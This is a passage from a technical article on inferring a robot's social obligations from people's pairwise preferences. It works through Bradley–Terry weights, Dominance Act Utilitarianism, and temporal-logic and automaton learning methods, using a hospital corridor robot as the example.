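In the corridor, v(h1) appears only in the terms for the pair h1 and h3, which are 73 ln P + 27 ln(1 − P), where P is the chance that a respondent prefers h1. As v(h1) rises, these terms change at the rate 73 − 100P, so they reach their maximum when P is 0.73. The model then predicts exactly the split that the respondents produced. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in value gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the number who chose h1 divided by the number who chose h3:

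v(h1) − v(h3) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1.0.

In the same way, v(h2) − v(h3) is ln(62/38), or about 0.5, and v(h3) − v(h4) is ln(88/12), or about 2.0. With h3 set to 0, the values and weights are as follows:

| History | Value | How the weights produce it |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.0 | giving way (+1.0) |
| h2 | 0.5 | giving way (+1.0) and late delivery (−0.5) |
| h3 | 0 | no weighted event |
| h4 | −2.0 | making the patient step aside (−2.0) |

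With more executions and overlapping pairs, there is usually no simple formula for the answer. But the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and a computer can reach it by repeatedly adjusting the weights to increase the log-likelihood.

The values also yield predictions for pairs nobody has judged. About 62% of respondents should prefer h1 to h2, 92% h2 to h4, and 95% h1 to h4. Comparing h1 with h4 is redundant for Kingston and Egerstedt's algorithm but informative here, because an actual split of 70 to 30 would suggest that the model is wrong.

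DAU only considers which of two values is larger, so changing the numbers without changing their order leaves the obligations the same. In Shea-Blymyer's survey, for example, a small model of rules for holiday cottages gives a value of 9 to having no fence, 8 to a white fence and 7 to a fence of another colour. The values 100, 8 and −3 would produce the same obligations. When values are sums, however, the sizes of the weights affect the order. Suppose a robot meets three patients, gives way to two of them, makes the third step aside, and delivers late. The Bradley–Terry weights give this execution 2.0 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the value of 0 for going ahead three times with plenty of room. The weights from the inequalities give it 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which is better. Thus the two methods disagree about an execution that no respondent has seen, even though they agree on the winner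 of each of the three pairs.

Neither method has tested whether adding the weights is right, because once h3 is fixed at 0, three weights can reproduce any values for the other three histories. Testing this requires a new execution, such as one where the robot goes ahead with room to spare but arrives late because a lift is out of order. If lateness always has a weight of −0.5, about 62 of 100 respondents should prefer h3 to this execution. If 80 do, the log-odds are 1.4, and lateness seems to matter more here than it did when the robot gave way. Perhaps respondents excuse a delay caused by the robot's consideration for the patient. The designer would then need separate weights for the two kinds of late delivery.

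### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same number to every value leaves the differences unchanged, so the comparisons cannot show where zero should be. Setting h3 to 0 was a convention. This is harmless as long as every execution involves meeting exactly one patient, but it can cause problems in a larger model.

Another set of weights, with 0 for giving way, −1.0 for going ahead and the others as before, fits the respondents' answers equally well. The values become 0 for h1, −0.5 for h2, −1.0 for h3 and −3.0 for h4, so all the differences stay the same. But the two sets can lead to different behaviour when the robot can choose between an empty corridor and one with a patient in it. Under the original weights, the robot gets +1.0 for meeting the patient and giving way, but 0 for taking the empty corridor, so it could raise its score by seeking out patients to give way to. Under the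 alternative weights, both routes are worth 0. Hardly anyone would endorse a duty to use the busier corridor, but none of the three comparisons rules it out. To rule it out, respondents would have to compare routes with different numbers of patients.

The pairs also have to be connected. If respondents had compared h1 only with h2, and h3 only with h4, their answers would show how much they disliked lateness and how much they disliked making a patient step aside. But the designer could still raise the values of h1 and h2 by the same amount, however large, without affecting the fit, so collecting more answers about those two pairs would not help determine whether the robot should give way.

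The scale is arbitrary in the inequality method too. Changing the margin from 1 to 10 multiplies every weight by 10 but doesn't change how the executions rank. Kingston and Egerstedt set the scale another way, by requiring the weights to add up to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes a scale, because a difference of 1 in value always means a split of about 73 to 27. But that scale measures how consistently people choose rather than how much they care, so near-unanimous agreement about something trivial produces a large weight. If 99 of 100 respondents prefer a robot with quiet wheels to one with a squeak, the difference in value is ln 99, or about 4.6. This is more than twice the penalty for making a patient step aside, although few people would think the squeak is worse. A designer who wants to know how serious an offence is has to ask about trade-offs, for instance by asking respondents to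 compare a quiet robot that makes a patient step aside with a squeaky robot that does not.

Careless answers also affect the scale. If a fifth of the respondents in the corridor study had chosen at random, the splits would have been about 68 to 32, 60 to 40 and 80 to 20. The values of h1, h2 and h4 would have shrunk to about 0.8, 0.4 and −1.4, but their order would be unchanged. If the careless respondents had judged only some of the pairs, only the weights from those pairs would shrink, which could change how longer executions rank.

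### Errors and cycles

Even when every respondent is careful, 100 answers leave considerable uncertainty. The standard error of a log-odds estimate is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of respondents who chose each option. For h1 and h3 this is √(1/73 + 1/27), or about 0.23. A 95% confidence interval spans about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the weight for giving way could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, and the weight for making the patient step aside from −2.6 to −1.4.

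The weight for a late delivery is less certain still, because it is the difference between two estimates, v(h2) and v(h1). If the errors in those estimates are independent, the weight's interval runs from −1.1 to 0.1. This includes 0, so the study has not established that respondents mind the delay. If another 100 respondents compared h1 and h2 directly and 62 of them preferred h1, the interval would narrow to about −0.8 to −0.2, and the designer could be reasonably confident that respondents do mind it.

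It is also useful to know how far the weights move when a few answers change. If one of the 73 respondents switches from h1 to h3, the value of h1 falls by 0.05. If one of the 88 switches from h3 to h4, the value of h4 rises by 0.09. In general, one switched answer among n moves the log-odds by about

1 / (n × P × (1 − P)),

so the most lopsided pairs are the most sensitive. With the squeaky robot, a single respondent who switched sides would reduce the difference from 4.6 to 3.9. If the vote were unanimous, the model would have no finite estimate, because it can always make unanimous answers a little more probable by moving the values further apart. Statisticians usually deal with this by penalising large values or by adding half an answer to each side. With 100 answers to none, the second remedy gives a difference of ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3, most of which reflects the choice of half an answer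 and not anything the respondents said.

A change in the order of two values matters more than a change in their size, since the order determines the obligations. Thirteen of the 62 respondents who prefer h2 to h3 would have to switch sides to reverse the order of those two values. As respondents switch, the difference between the values under the inequality method stays at exactly 1 until the majority disappears, then jumps to −1. The Bradley–Terry difference instead shrinks steadily towards 0, so the designer can at least see that a reversal is near.

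More answers reduce random error, but some contradictions remain however many people answer. For example, three videos might show a robot passing a patient slowly at 50 centimetres (A), a little faster at 60 (B), and faster still at 70 (C). A respondent may not notice a difference of 10 centimetres, and so prefer A to B and B to C because the robot is slower. But the same respondent may notice the 20-centimetre difference between A and C, and prefer C because the robot keeps farther away. No numbers can represent this cycle, since v(A) would have to be greater than v(B), v(B) greater than v(C), and v(C) greater than v(A).

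A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. Suppose a third of respondents rank the videos A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Kingston and Egerstedt assume there are no cycles, but a designer who collects answers from the public may still get them.

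Both fitting methods will still return numbers. The three differences in value around the cycle always add up to 0, but the margins require them to add up to at least 3, so the method with slack can only choose where to put the shortfall. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three videos the same value and predicts even splits. The respondents do have preferences, although equal values would normally suggest that they are indifferent. The designer can't find this mistake by looking only at the weights, but can find it by checking the predictions against the answers. The model predicts that 50% of the group will prefer A to B, but about 67% did.

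### Choosing the next pair

Since respondents tire quickly, a designer will want to ask about the most informative pairs. In Kingston and Egerstedt's second model, which scores each option by its distance from an unknown ideal, a single answer can narrow down where that ideal lies. Suppose people have an ideal distance for a robot passing a patient, and think the robot behaves worse the further it departs from that distance in either direction. If a respondent prefers a pass at 90 centimetres to one at 50, the ideal must be more than 70, the midpoint. If the same respondent prefers 90 to 130, the ideal must be less than 110. With several features instead of one, each answer places the ideal on one side of a flat boundary, and together the answers confine it to a region with flat sides.

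Kingston and Egerstedt also give a simple procedure for a long series of answers, which stores only the current estimate of the ideal. If a new answer agrees with the estimate, the estimate stays the same. If not, the procedure can move it to the nearest point on the boundary. For example, if the estimate is 40 centimetres, a preference for 90 over 50 would move it to 70, the midpoint of the two options. They prove that the estimate converges on the true ideal when the pairs are random and the answers always fit the model. In a simulated example with two features, the estimate started at (−15, 15) and ended near the ideal at (17, 0). However, a mistaken answer can move the estimate away from the ideal.

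Choosing the pairs deliberately is faster. Once the ideal is known to lie between 70 and 110 centimetres, comparing 80 with 100 cuts the range in half, because the midpoint is 90. Two more well-chosen pairs reduce it to 5 centimetres. Comparing 20 with 60 would be a waste because the answer is already certain. Engineers use the term active selection for methods in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied active selection to simulated driving in 2017. Their algorithm generated pairs of trajectories so that each answer would rule out as many of the possible weights as it could.

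When answers are noisy, picking the pair with the least predictable answer is a poor rule. Two identical videos would produce a perfectly unpredictable answer, and it would be worthless. A better rule for the Bradley–Terry model multiplies P(1 − P), which is largest when the answer is hard to predict, by the variance of the estimated difference in value, which is 0 for identical executions. In the corridor, the scores for the next answer are:

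| Next pair | Predicted split | Variance of the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 62 to 38 | 0.093 | 0.022 |
| h2 and h4 | 92 to 8 | 0.137 | 0.010 |
| h1 and h3 again | 73 to 27 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| h1 and h4 | 95 to 5 | 0.145 | 0.007 |

The best choice is h1 and h2. They differ only in whether the delivery is late, and lateness has the least certain effect relative to its size.

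Active selection gives respondents one close call after another, which they may find more tiring than a mixture of easy and hard pairs. It can also hide errors in the model. The pair h1 and h4 has the lowest score because the model already predicts the answer with high confidence, but that confidence comes from adding up differences in value that nobody has checked against each other. If the prediction is wrong, an algorithm following the rule may take a long time to select the question that would expose the error. A sensible precaution is to reserve some questions for randomly chosen pairs and use those answers only to test the predictions.

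## From values to obligations

The comparisons give every history a value, and Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) derives obligations from those values. The philosopher John Horty developed DAU in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe it as the deontic logic of utility maximisation in non-deterministic systems, where an agent's action does not fully determine what happens next. Applying it to the corridor requires exact definitions of an action, a guarantee and dominance.

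### Actions as sets of histories

Horty represents time as a tree of moments. Each moment has one past but may have several futures. A history is a path through the tree that starts at the root and continues without end. Four histories (h1, h2, h3 and h4) pass through the moment when the robot meets the patient.

The robot rules out some of these histories by acting, so Horty identifies an action with the set of histories it leaves open. Giving way is the set {h1, h2}, and going ahead is {h3, h4}. Every history belongs to exactly one of the robot's actions.

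*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) sets out two further conditions. An agent cannot choose now between histories that separate only later, so a robot in the corridor cannot already choose how it will behave at the lift. Agents who act at the same moment are also independent, meaning that every combination of their actions leaves at least one history open.

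A proposition corresponds to a set of histories too, namely those in which it is true. "The patient does not have to step aside" corresponds to {h1, h2, h3}. An agent sees to it that a proposition A is true if A is true in every history its action leaves open:

Choice(h) ⊆ |A|,

where Choice(h) is the action that contains the history h, and |A| is the set of histories in which A is true. A robot that gives way sees to it that the patient does not have to step aside. In h3 the patient doesn't have to step aside either, but the robot has not seen to it, because going ahead could have led to h4.

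By this definition, the robot also sees to it that the corridor has walls, since that is true in every history. Logicians have a stricter version, "deliberative" seeing to it, which also requires the proposition to be false in at least one history. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define obligation with the looser version because it gives a simpler logic. As a result, a robot formally ought to ensure everything that is inevitable, which causes problems when something bad is inevitable.

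### Dominance and the dominance ought

To compare actions, DAU first needs a way to compare sets of histories. A set Y is at least as good as a set Z if every history in Y is at least as good as every history in Z:

Z ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in Z and every h′ in Y.

In other words, the worst history in Y must be at least as good as the best history in Z. This condition is demanding. In an example from Shea-Blymyer, one action leads to a history worth 8 and another leaves open two histories, worth 7 and 9. Neither action is at least as good as the other, because 8 is more than 7 but less than 9.

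When other agents act at the same moment, the comparison takes place separately for each combination of choices they could make. Such a combination is a background state, S. An action K′ is at least as good as K if

K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every background state S.

K′ dominates K if this is true and the reverse is not. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and an agent with a finite number of actions has at least one that is optimal. The agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A.

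If there is only one optimal action, the agent ought to ensure everything that action guarantees. If there are several, the agent only has to ensure what all of them guarantee. In Shea-Blymyer's example, the proposition A is true in the histories worth 8 and 7 but false in the history worth 9. Since the second action doesn't guarantee A, the agent has no obligation to ensure A.

AIhub notes that norms, unlike the formulas of classical logic, are not true or false. This is easy to accept for an instruction such as "Give way!", but an ought formula in DAU is true or false relative to a model and its values. The formula expresses what follows from the respondents' preferences, not whether a best action is really a duty.

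### The obligation in the corridor

Under the Bradley–Terry weights, the histories in which the robot gives way have values of 1.0 and 0.5, and those in which it goes ahead have values of 0 and −2.0. If the patient's conduct is a matter of chance, the only comparison needed is between the worst history of giving way, worth 0.5, and the best history of going ahead, worth 0. The first is higher, so giving way dominates.

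Giving way is therefore the only optimal action. The patient does not have to step aside in either h1 or h2, so the robot ought to ensure that the patient does not have to step aside. It has no obligation to deliver on time, because the delivery is late in h2.

This obligation exists in all four histories, including h4, where the robot breaches it. This isn't a contradiction, because the obligation depends on which actions are optimal, not on which one the robot takes. DAU thus avoids the problem with using □ for "ought". The robot also breaches its obligation in h3, but an inspector who looked only at what happened to the patient would miss this because nobody has to step aside.

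Whether the obligation exists depends only on the values of h2, the worst history of giving way, and h3, the best history of going ahead. The value of h4 could be −0.1 or −100 without making any difference. In the invented study, 62 of 100 respondents preferred h2 to h3, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their values runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Because the lower end is just above zero, the obligation is only narrowly secure against sampling error.

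This affects which questions a designer should ask. The rule for choosing informative pairs selected h1 and h2 next because it is designed to estimate the weights precisely. A designer who cares mainly about the obligation would do better to collect more answers about h2 and h3.

### How a few answers can remove the obligation

If only 45 of the 100 respondents prefer h2 to h3, the value of h2 falls to ln(45/55), or about −0.2. Giving way now has values of 1.0 and −0.2, while going ahead still has values of 0 and −2.0. Giving way no longer dominates, because −0.2 is less than 0. Going ahead doesn't dominate either, because −2.0 is less than 1.0.

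Both actions are now optimal, and together they leave all four histories open. The robot ought to ensure only what is true in all four, so it is no longer obliged to spare the patient and may go ahead. Seventeen respondents have changed their minds about a late delivery. Views on making a patient step aside are unchanged, and the 88 respondents who thought h4 worse than h3 still think so.

Expected utility gives a different result. If the two outcomes of each action are equally likely, giving way has an average value of 0.4 and going ahead has an average of −1.0. More generally, let p be the chance that the patient rests if the robot gives way, and q the chance that the patient has to step aside if it goes ahead. The expected values are

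- 1.0 − 1.2p for giving way
- −2.0q for going ahead.

Giving way is worth −0.2 even if the patient is certain to rest, so it has the higher expected value whenever the chance of making the patient step aside is more than 10%. DAU does not use these probabilities, so the obligation would disappear even if a patient stopped to rest only once in a million encounters.

A more detailed model can remove duties in the same way. Suppose the original 62 respondents still prefer h2 to h3, but the designer adds a history in which the robot gives way and blocks a porter pushing a bed. If this history has a value of −1, giving way no longer dominates, no matter how rarely a porter is there. Except where values are tied, adding outcomes to an action can break its dominance over another action but never create it. Designers who want their robots to have duties therefore have an incentive to leave out rare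 events, which is worrying in a method for specifying safe conduct.

On the other hand, DAU needs less information, since it requires no probabilities and does not use the sizes of the values. The 10% threshold depends on those sizes, which do not measure how much respondents care, so it does not imply that they would accept a 9% chance of making a patient step aside.

Some logicians have based obligations on expected utility instead. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take the probabilities from the agent's beliefs. In their example, inspired by the 1982 film *The Verdict*, a mistake on a hospital chart leads an anaesthetist to believe that a patient has not eaten for hours. She gives an anaesthetic that is deadly after a recent meal, and the patient dies. She caused the death, but she did what she ought to have done given her justified beliefs. Their logic has separate operators for what an agent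 ought to do given the facts, its knowledge and its beliefs. A designer could use this distinction to classify the behaviour of a robot that cuts in front of a patient because a faulty sensor reported an empty corridor.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have since developed their own successor to DAU, called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which defines an action's value as an average over its histories (*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025).

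### Is the patient chance or another agent?

The obligation disappeared partly because the example treated the patient's conduct as a matter of chance. The patient could instead be an agent who chooses, at the same moment as the robot, whether to keep walking along the wall or stop in the middle of the corridor. The four histories then fit into a table, with the values from the case where only 45 respondents prefer h2 to h3.

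| Patient's choice | Robot gives way | Robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on along the wall | h1: 1.0 | h3: 0 |
| Stops in the middle | h2: −0.2 | h4: −2.0 |

DAU now compares the robot's actions one row at a time. Giving way is better both if the patient walks on (1.0 against 0) and if the patient stops (−0.2 against −2.0). It therefore dominates, so the robot once again ought to ensure that the patient does not have to step aside. The comparison between h2 and h3 is no longer decisive, because those histories are in different rows.

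Both versions use the same answers and values, so the designer's choice of model determines whether the robot has the duty. The row-by-row comparison is appropriate only if the patient would do the same thing whatever the robot did. If the patient stops because the robot has stopped, the patient's choice comes after the robot's. The patient's possible reactions to the robot giving way then all belong to that one action, and DAU compares them together, as it does with chance outcomes. This model is probably more realistic in a narrow corridor, where people watch a robot and react to it.

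Treating the patient as an agent also raises the question of whose values the numbers represent. The shared scale relies on Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's simplifying assumption that all agents work towards a common goal. Without this assumption, individual duties can lead to poor results for everyone.

Shea-Blymyer describes a game from the literature on a close relative of DAU that illustrates this. One player has two left shoes and the other has two right shoes. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, how many shoes to give away. Depending on what the other player does, a player gets:

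- 2, 4 or 6 points for giving none
- 1, 3 or 4 points for giving one
- 0, 1 or 2 points for giving both.

Giving away no shoes is the dominant strategy, so each player ought to keep both shoes, and each ends up with 2 points. If both had breached this obligation by giving away one shoe, each would have had 3.

Giving the players a common goal removes the harmful duty but doesn't replace it with a helpful one. Suppose the value of each outcome is the sum of the two scores. Giving none is then worth 4, 5 or 6, giving one is worth 5, 6 or 5, and giving both is worth 6, 5 or 4. No action dominates another, so neither player is obliged to give any particular number of shoes. Two delivery robots at a doorway could be in the same position, where the best outcome is for one of them to wait but neither has a duty to.

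### Different inference methods, different obligations

The 2021 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas includes an experiment on how much obligations differ between inference methods. The corridor example helps explain when they differ. In the version with chance, fitting by inequalities and fitting the Bradley–Terry model give the same obligation, except possibly when the vote is tied. Both methods put h2 above h3 when most respondents prefer h2 and below h3 when most do not, and the obligation depends only on that order.

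The methods can disagree about longer executions, as they did about the late delivery in which the robot gives way to two patients and makes a third step aside. Suppose the robot knows that this will happen on a busy route, and that on a wide route it can go ahead past three patients with plenty of room. The difference in values now becomes a difference in obligations:

| Method | Busy route | Wide route | What the robot ought to do |
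|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −0.5 | 0 | Take the wide route |
| Inequalities with slack | 1 | 0 | Take the busy route |

Under the inequality method, the robot ought to take a route on which a patient is certain to have to step aside.

It makes more sense to derive the obligations under each method and investigate the ones that differ than to compare the weights. Even a tiny difference in weights can reverse an obligation if two values are close together, so comparing the weights would not show how serious a disagreement is. In this case, the designer could ask respondents to compare the two routes directly.

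### Conditional obligations

Many social norms apply only under certain conditions. DAU expresses them with a conditional ought, "under the condition B, the agent ought to ensure A". This works much like the ordinary ought, except that it compares only actions that leave open at least one history in which B is true, and compares them using only histories in which B is true. An action doesn't have to guarantee B, because B may be outside the agent's control.

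In the corridor example, the robot can be obliged to give way both under a condition and under its opposite, yet have no unconditional obligation to do so. This happens in the version where the patient's conduct is chance and only 45 respondents prefer h2 to h3. If the condition is that nobody is inconvenienced, only h1 and h3 count, with values of 1.0 and 0, so the robot ought to give way. If the condition is that somebody is inconvenienced, only h2 and h4 count, with values of −0.2 and −2.0, so again it ought to give way.

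The robot has no unconditional obligation to give way, even though one of these conditions must be true. This is because reasoning by cases is unreliable when an action can affect which case arises. For example, a student might argue that there is no point in revising, because revision is a waste of time both for someone who is going to pass and for someone who is going to fail. This ignores the effect of revision on the chance of passing. Similarly, giving way may affect whether anyone suffers an inconvenience. Reasoning by cases is sound in the version with the table, where the patient's choice doesn't depend on the robot's.

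### What the robot ought to do after a breach

Conditional obligations are particularly useful for what logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent has breached another obligation. The rules for holiday cottages in Shea-Blymyer's survey are a well-known example:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- There is a fence.

These rules make sense to most people, but they are hard to express in standard deontic logic, where something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. If the fence cannot be removed, it exists in every possible world, including every ideal one. So there ought to be a fence, but under the rules there also ought not to be one, and anything follows from this contradiction.

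In the DAU version, having no fence (9) dominates a white fence (8) and a fence of another colour (7), so the owner ought to ensure that there is no fence. If there is a fence, only the two fence options are compared, and the white one dominates, so the owner ought to ensure that the fence is white.

An ordinary if would not work in "if there is a fence, then the owner ought to ensure that it is white", because the ought would still compare all three options. Having no fence would still be the best option, and it doesn't guarantee a white fence, so the sentence would be false for an owner who was building a fence.

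Shea-Blymyer finds that the three statements are consistent in DAU if "there is a fence" means that a fence is possible, or that the owner sees to it that there is one. They are inconsistent if it means that a fence is unavoidable, because under the looser version of "sees to it", whatever is unavoidable is obligatory.

A robot usually discovers a breach after it has happened. DAU deals with this by recomputing the robot's obligations at each moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car behind a slower one. It ought to stay in its lane, because passing in the opposite lane risks a head-on collision. If it passes anyway, the best histories still open are those in which it returns to its lane, so it now ought to return. The designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this.

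This is also useful when someone ought to help a friend on Tuesday and, if they don't, ought to apologise on Wednesday. In standard deontic logic, the person ought both to help and to apologise for not helping, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. In DAU, the obligation to help no longer exists by Wednesday because it is too late to help, leaving only the question of whether to apologise. But DAU may not produce even a conditional obligation on Monday to apologise on Wednesday, because nothing the person does on Monday guarantees an apology two days later.

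An agent that breaches an obligation doesn't always have to make up for it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that if someone ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, they should have an obligation to go tomorrow. They prove how obligations in DAU carry over from one moment to the next in such cases. In the example with the histories worth 7, 8 and 9, by contrast, the agent initially ought to ensure A because its best action guarantees A and leads only to histories worth 10. If it takes the other action, it can still guarantee A but is no longer obliged to.

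A robot's obligations after a breach also depend on how the designer computes the values. Suppose a robot has already made one patient step aside, with a weight of −2, and now meets another. It can pass this patient too closely, with a weight of −1, or keep its distance, with a weight of 0. If the designer adds the weights, the totals are −3 and −2, so the robot ought to keep its distance. If an execution's value is that of its worst transition, both executions have a value of −2. Neither action dominates, so the robot has no obligation to keep its distance, or to avoid any other smaller offence for the rest of the delivery.

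### Dilemmas and duties that cannot be met

Some situations seem to involve two duties that an agent cannot both fulfil. For example, two patients in equal pain might call a care robot at the same moment from opposite ends of the ward. If going to one is exactly as good as going to the other, both actions are optimal. Under DAU, the robot ought to go to one of them, but it has no obligation to go to either patient in particular. Many people would say instead that the robot ought to go to each of them, and that it owes an apology to the one it leaves waiting.

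Shea-Blymyer counts this as a weakness and concludes that DAU cannot effectively express true moral dilemmas. The weakness matters little when the robot is choosing an action, because it can go to either patient, but it matters more afterwards. Respondents may think that the robot should apologise to the patient who had to wait, but DAU can produce that duty only if the designer includes the apology in the model and collects comparisons about it.

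DAU's other weakness is that it cannot express obligations that nobody can fulfil. Shea-Blymyer points out that people can still reason about such norms and conclude that, even if all cottages had fences, an owner would ideally paint theirs white. DAU can support that conclusion, because a white fence is the best remaining option if having no fence is impossible. But it cannot express that there ought to be no fence. Similarly, if a hospital robot could not avoid blocking a patient, it would still have a duty under DAU to choose the least bad option, but DAU would not record that the robot was failing the patient. The hospital would lose a useful sign that it needed a wider corridor or a smaller robot.

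One repair Shea-Blymyer considers is defeasible logic, in which a later consideration can cancel an obligation. This could release an agent from a duty it cannot meet, but critics argue that no one could then tell whether the agent had violated the norm or had permission to ignore it. Defeasible logic could also settle a dilemma by giving one duty more weight, but DAU already ranks histories by preference, and two equally good options remain equally good. Another repair is paraconsistent logic, which would let the robot have conflicting duties without the contradiction implying every other statement, but its designers would have to give up some widely accepted rules of inference.

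## Learning rules and constraints directly from comparisons

Under DAU, a robot's obligations depend on how the designer models the patient and on which rare events the model includes. Several research groups avoid this modelling by searching directly for a rule or constraint that agrees with people's comparisons. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the rule the designer must write beforehand.

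### Fitting weights inside a known rule

Sometimes the designer knows the rule and only wants to learn how people like a robot to behave within it. A car must stop at a stop sign, for example, but passengers may disagree about how gently it should brake. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) expresses the traffic rule in signal temporal logic, which handles measurements such as speed and distance over time. This logic gives each execution a robustness, a number that is positive if the execution satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks it, and further from zero the wider the margin. The method attaches a positive weight to each part of the rule, then searches for weights that give the preferred executions higher robustness.

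Suppose the corridor robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the patient and always move slower than 1 metre per second. Both "and" and "always" take the smallest margin, so the robustness is

r = min(a × (closest distance − 0.5), b × (1 − top speed)),

where a and b are the weights. (The full method also gives each moment its own weight.)

| Pass | Closest distance | Top speed | r with a = 1, b = 1 | r with a = 3, b = 1 |
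|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 m | 0.1 m/s | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, A scores best. If a respondent prefers B because it is slower, setting a to 3 puts B ahead. Raising the weight on distance makes distance matter less, because the larger product is less likely to be the smallest one. No positive weights can put C ahead of A or B, because a negative number stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight. If a respondent prefers C, the algorithm cannot fit that answer, so it fits as many of the others as it can.

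Karagulle and colleagues tested this with eight people, who compared 50 pairs of simulated drives up to a stop sign and 50 up to a pedestrian crossing. All the drives obeyed the rules. For each person, the algorithm tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs and predicted the answers to the other 15. It was right 77.0% of the time for the stop sign and 91.4% for the crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for a Bradley–Terry model. With only eight participants, these differences are too small to show that the method predicts preferences better.

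The difference in safety is much larger. Karagulle and colleagues trained the models on one participant's answers, then tested them on 100 new pairs in which one drive obeyed the stop-sign rule and the other broke it. The Bradley–Terry model favoured the lawful drive in 40% of them, because its training data contained no unlawful drives. This rose to 87% when the training data included 50 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful drive. The weighted rule favoured the lawful drive every time, as the mathematics guarantees.

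Trying random weights may miss the best ones. An exact search is difficult because the unknown weights multiply one another when one part of a rule is nested inside another. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, take logarithms, which turn the products into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the algorithm first removes the parts of the rule that cannot affect the result. For example, if a robot has to visit room A or room B and visits only A, the algorithm can ignore its failure to visit B.

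They tested the new search on Formula 1 results from Monza. The rule described a good race using features such as starting position, lap times and pit stops, and the algorithm fitted the rule's weights to the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024. Among cars that finished the race, the fitted rule ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly for those years, compared with an average of 86.7% for random search. For the 2025 race, however, it ordered 81.7% correctly, compared with 82.5% for random search. When the data included cars that failed to start or finish, it did better than random search on the 2025 race (85.3% against 78.8%), but its accuracy fell to 64.7% when the researchers left lap times out of the rule. A better search therefore helps little if the designer has left something important out of the rule.

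This is a serious limitation for learning social obligations. The comparisons can show which lawful pass people like best, but the designer has already decided that 0.5 metres is far enough. If most respondents think a robot should never come within 0.7 metres, no choice of weights can express that.

### Learning the rule as an automaton

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn an automaton without requiring the designer to write a rule. The automaton ranks each execution by the state in which it ends. Unlike the weighted automaton of the 2021 method, it has no numbers on its transitions, and the algorithm must learn the states as well as their ranking.

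Their example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most prefers that the bee start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other kind of flower. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Between these are two outcomes that the supervisor considers incomparable: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. Incomparable outcomes differ from equally good ones. If two outcomes are equally good, a small improvement to one makes it the better of the two, but it may not if they are incomparable. A single numerical value for each execution cannot represent this distinction.

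For each pair of executions, the supervisor can answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The algorithm puts equally good executions in the same group and uses the other answers to order the groups. It then builds a tree with a separate state for every opening sequence of events. Finally, it tries to merge states and undoes any merger that forces executions from different groups into the same state.

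The mergers make the automaton small enough to read. But Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most a given number of states fits the answers is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. Their algorithm is efficient, and they prove that it finds the smallest correct automaton if the sample is rich enough. Roughly, the executions must cover every transition, and the comparisons must distinguish every pair of states and settle the order of the ranks.

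They tested it on the bee with randomly generated sequences and answers taken from the true automaton. The table shows in how many of ten attempts the algorithm recovered that automaton.

| Executions in the sample | Each compared with a third of the sample | Each compared with half of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

The obstacle is people's time rather than computing time, which was about 40 seconds for even the largest samples. Comparing each of 200 executions with half of the others takes at least 10,000 answers, or more than 55 hours at 20 seconds each. The answers in the experiment also contained no mistakes. A single mistaken "equally good" would join two groups that should be separate, so the algorithm would need to tolerate errors before it could learn from real respondents.

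Even so, learning the states could help with the care robot, whose model has to record whether the person last gave or withdrew consent. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm can learn what the robot has to remember, just as it learns that the bee must remember whether it started with tulips. The designer still has to include consent signals among the events, but does not need to know in advance that the most recent signal matters.

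### Penalties and constraints

A numerical penalty and a constraint can both discourage a robot from making a patient step aside. Enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty but not the constraint.

Suppose the hospital takes the Bradley–Terry weights from the corridor and adds a bonus of +3.0 for an on-time delivery. The robot must either go ahead and make the patient step aside, or give way and deliver late.

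| Action | Calculation | Score | Allowed if the robot must never make a patient step aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −2.0 + 3.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Give way | 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A robot that maximises its score will go ahead. If the designer raises the penalty to −20, the robot will give way here, but it will still go ahead if doing so gets seven later deliveries to the ward on time, because together they are worth 21. A robot under the constraint gives way in both cases.

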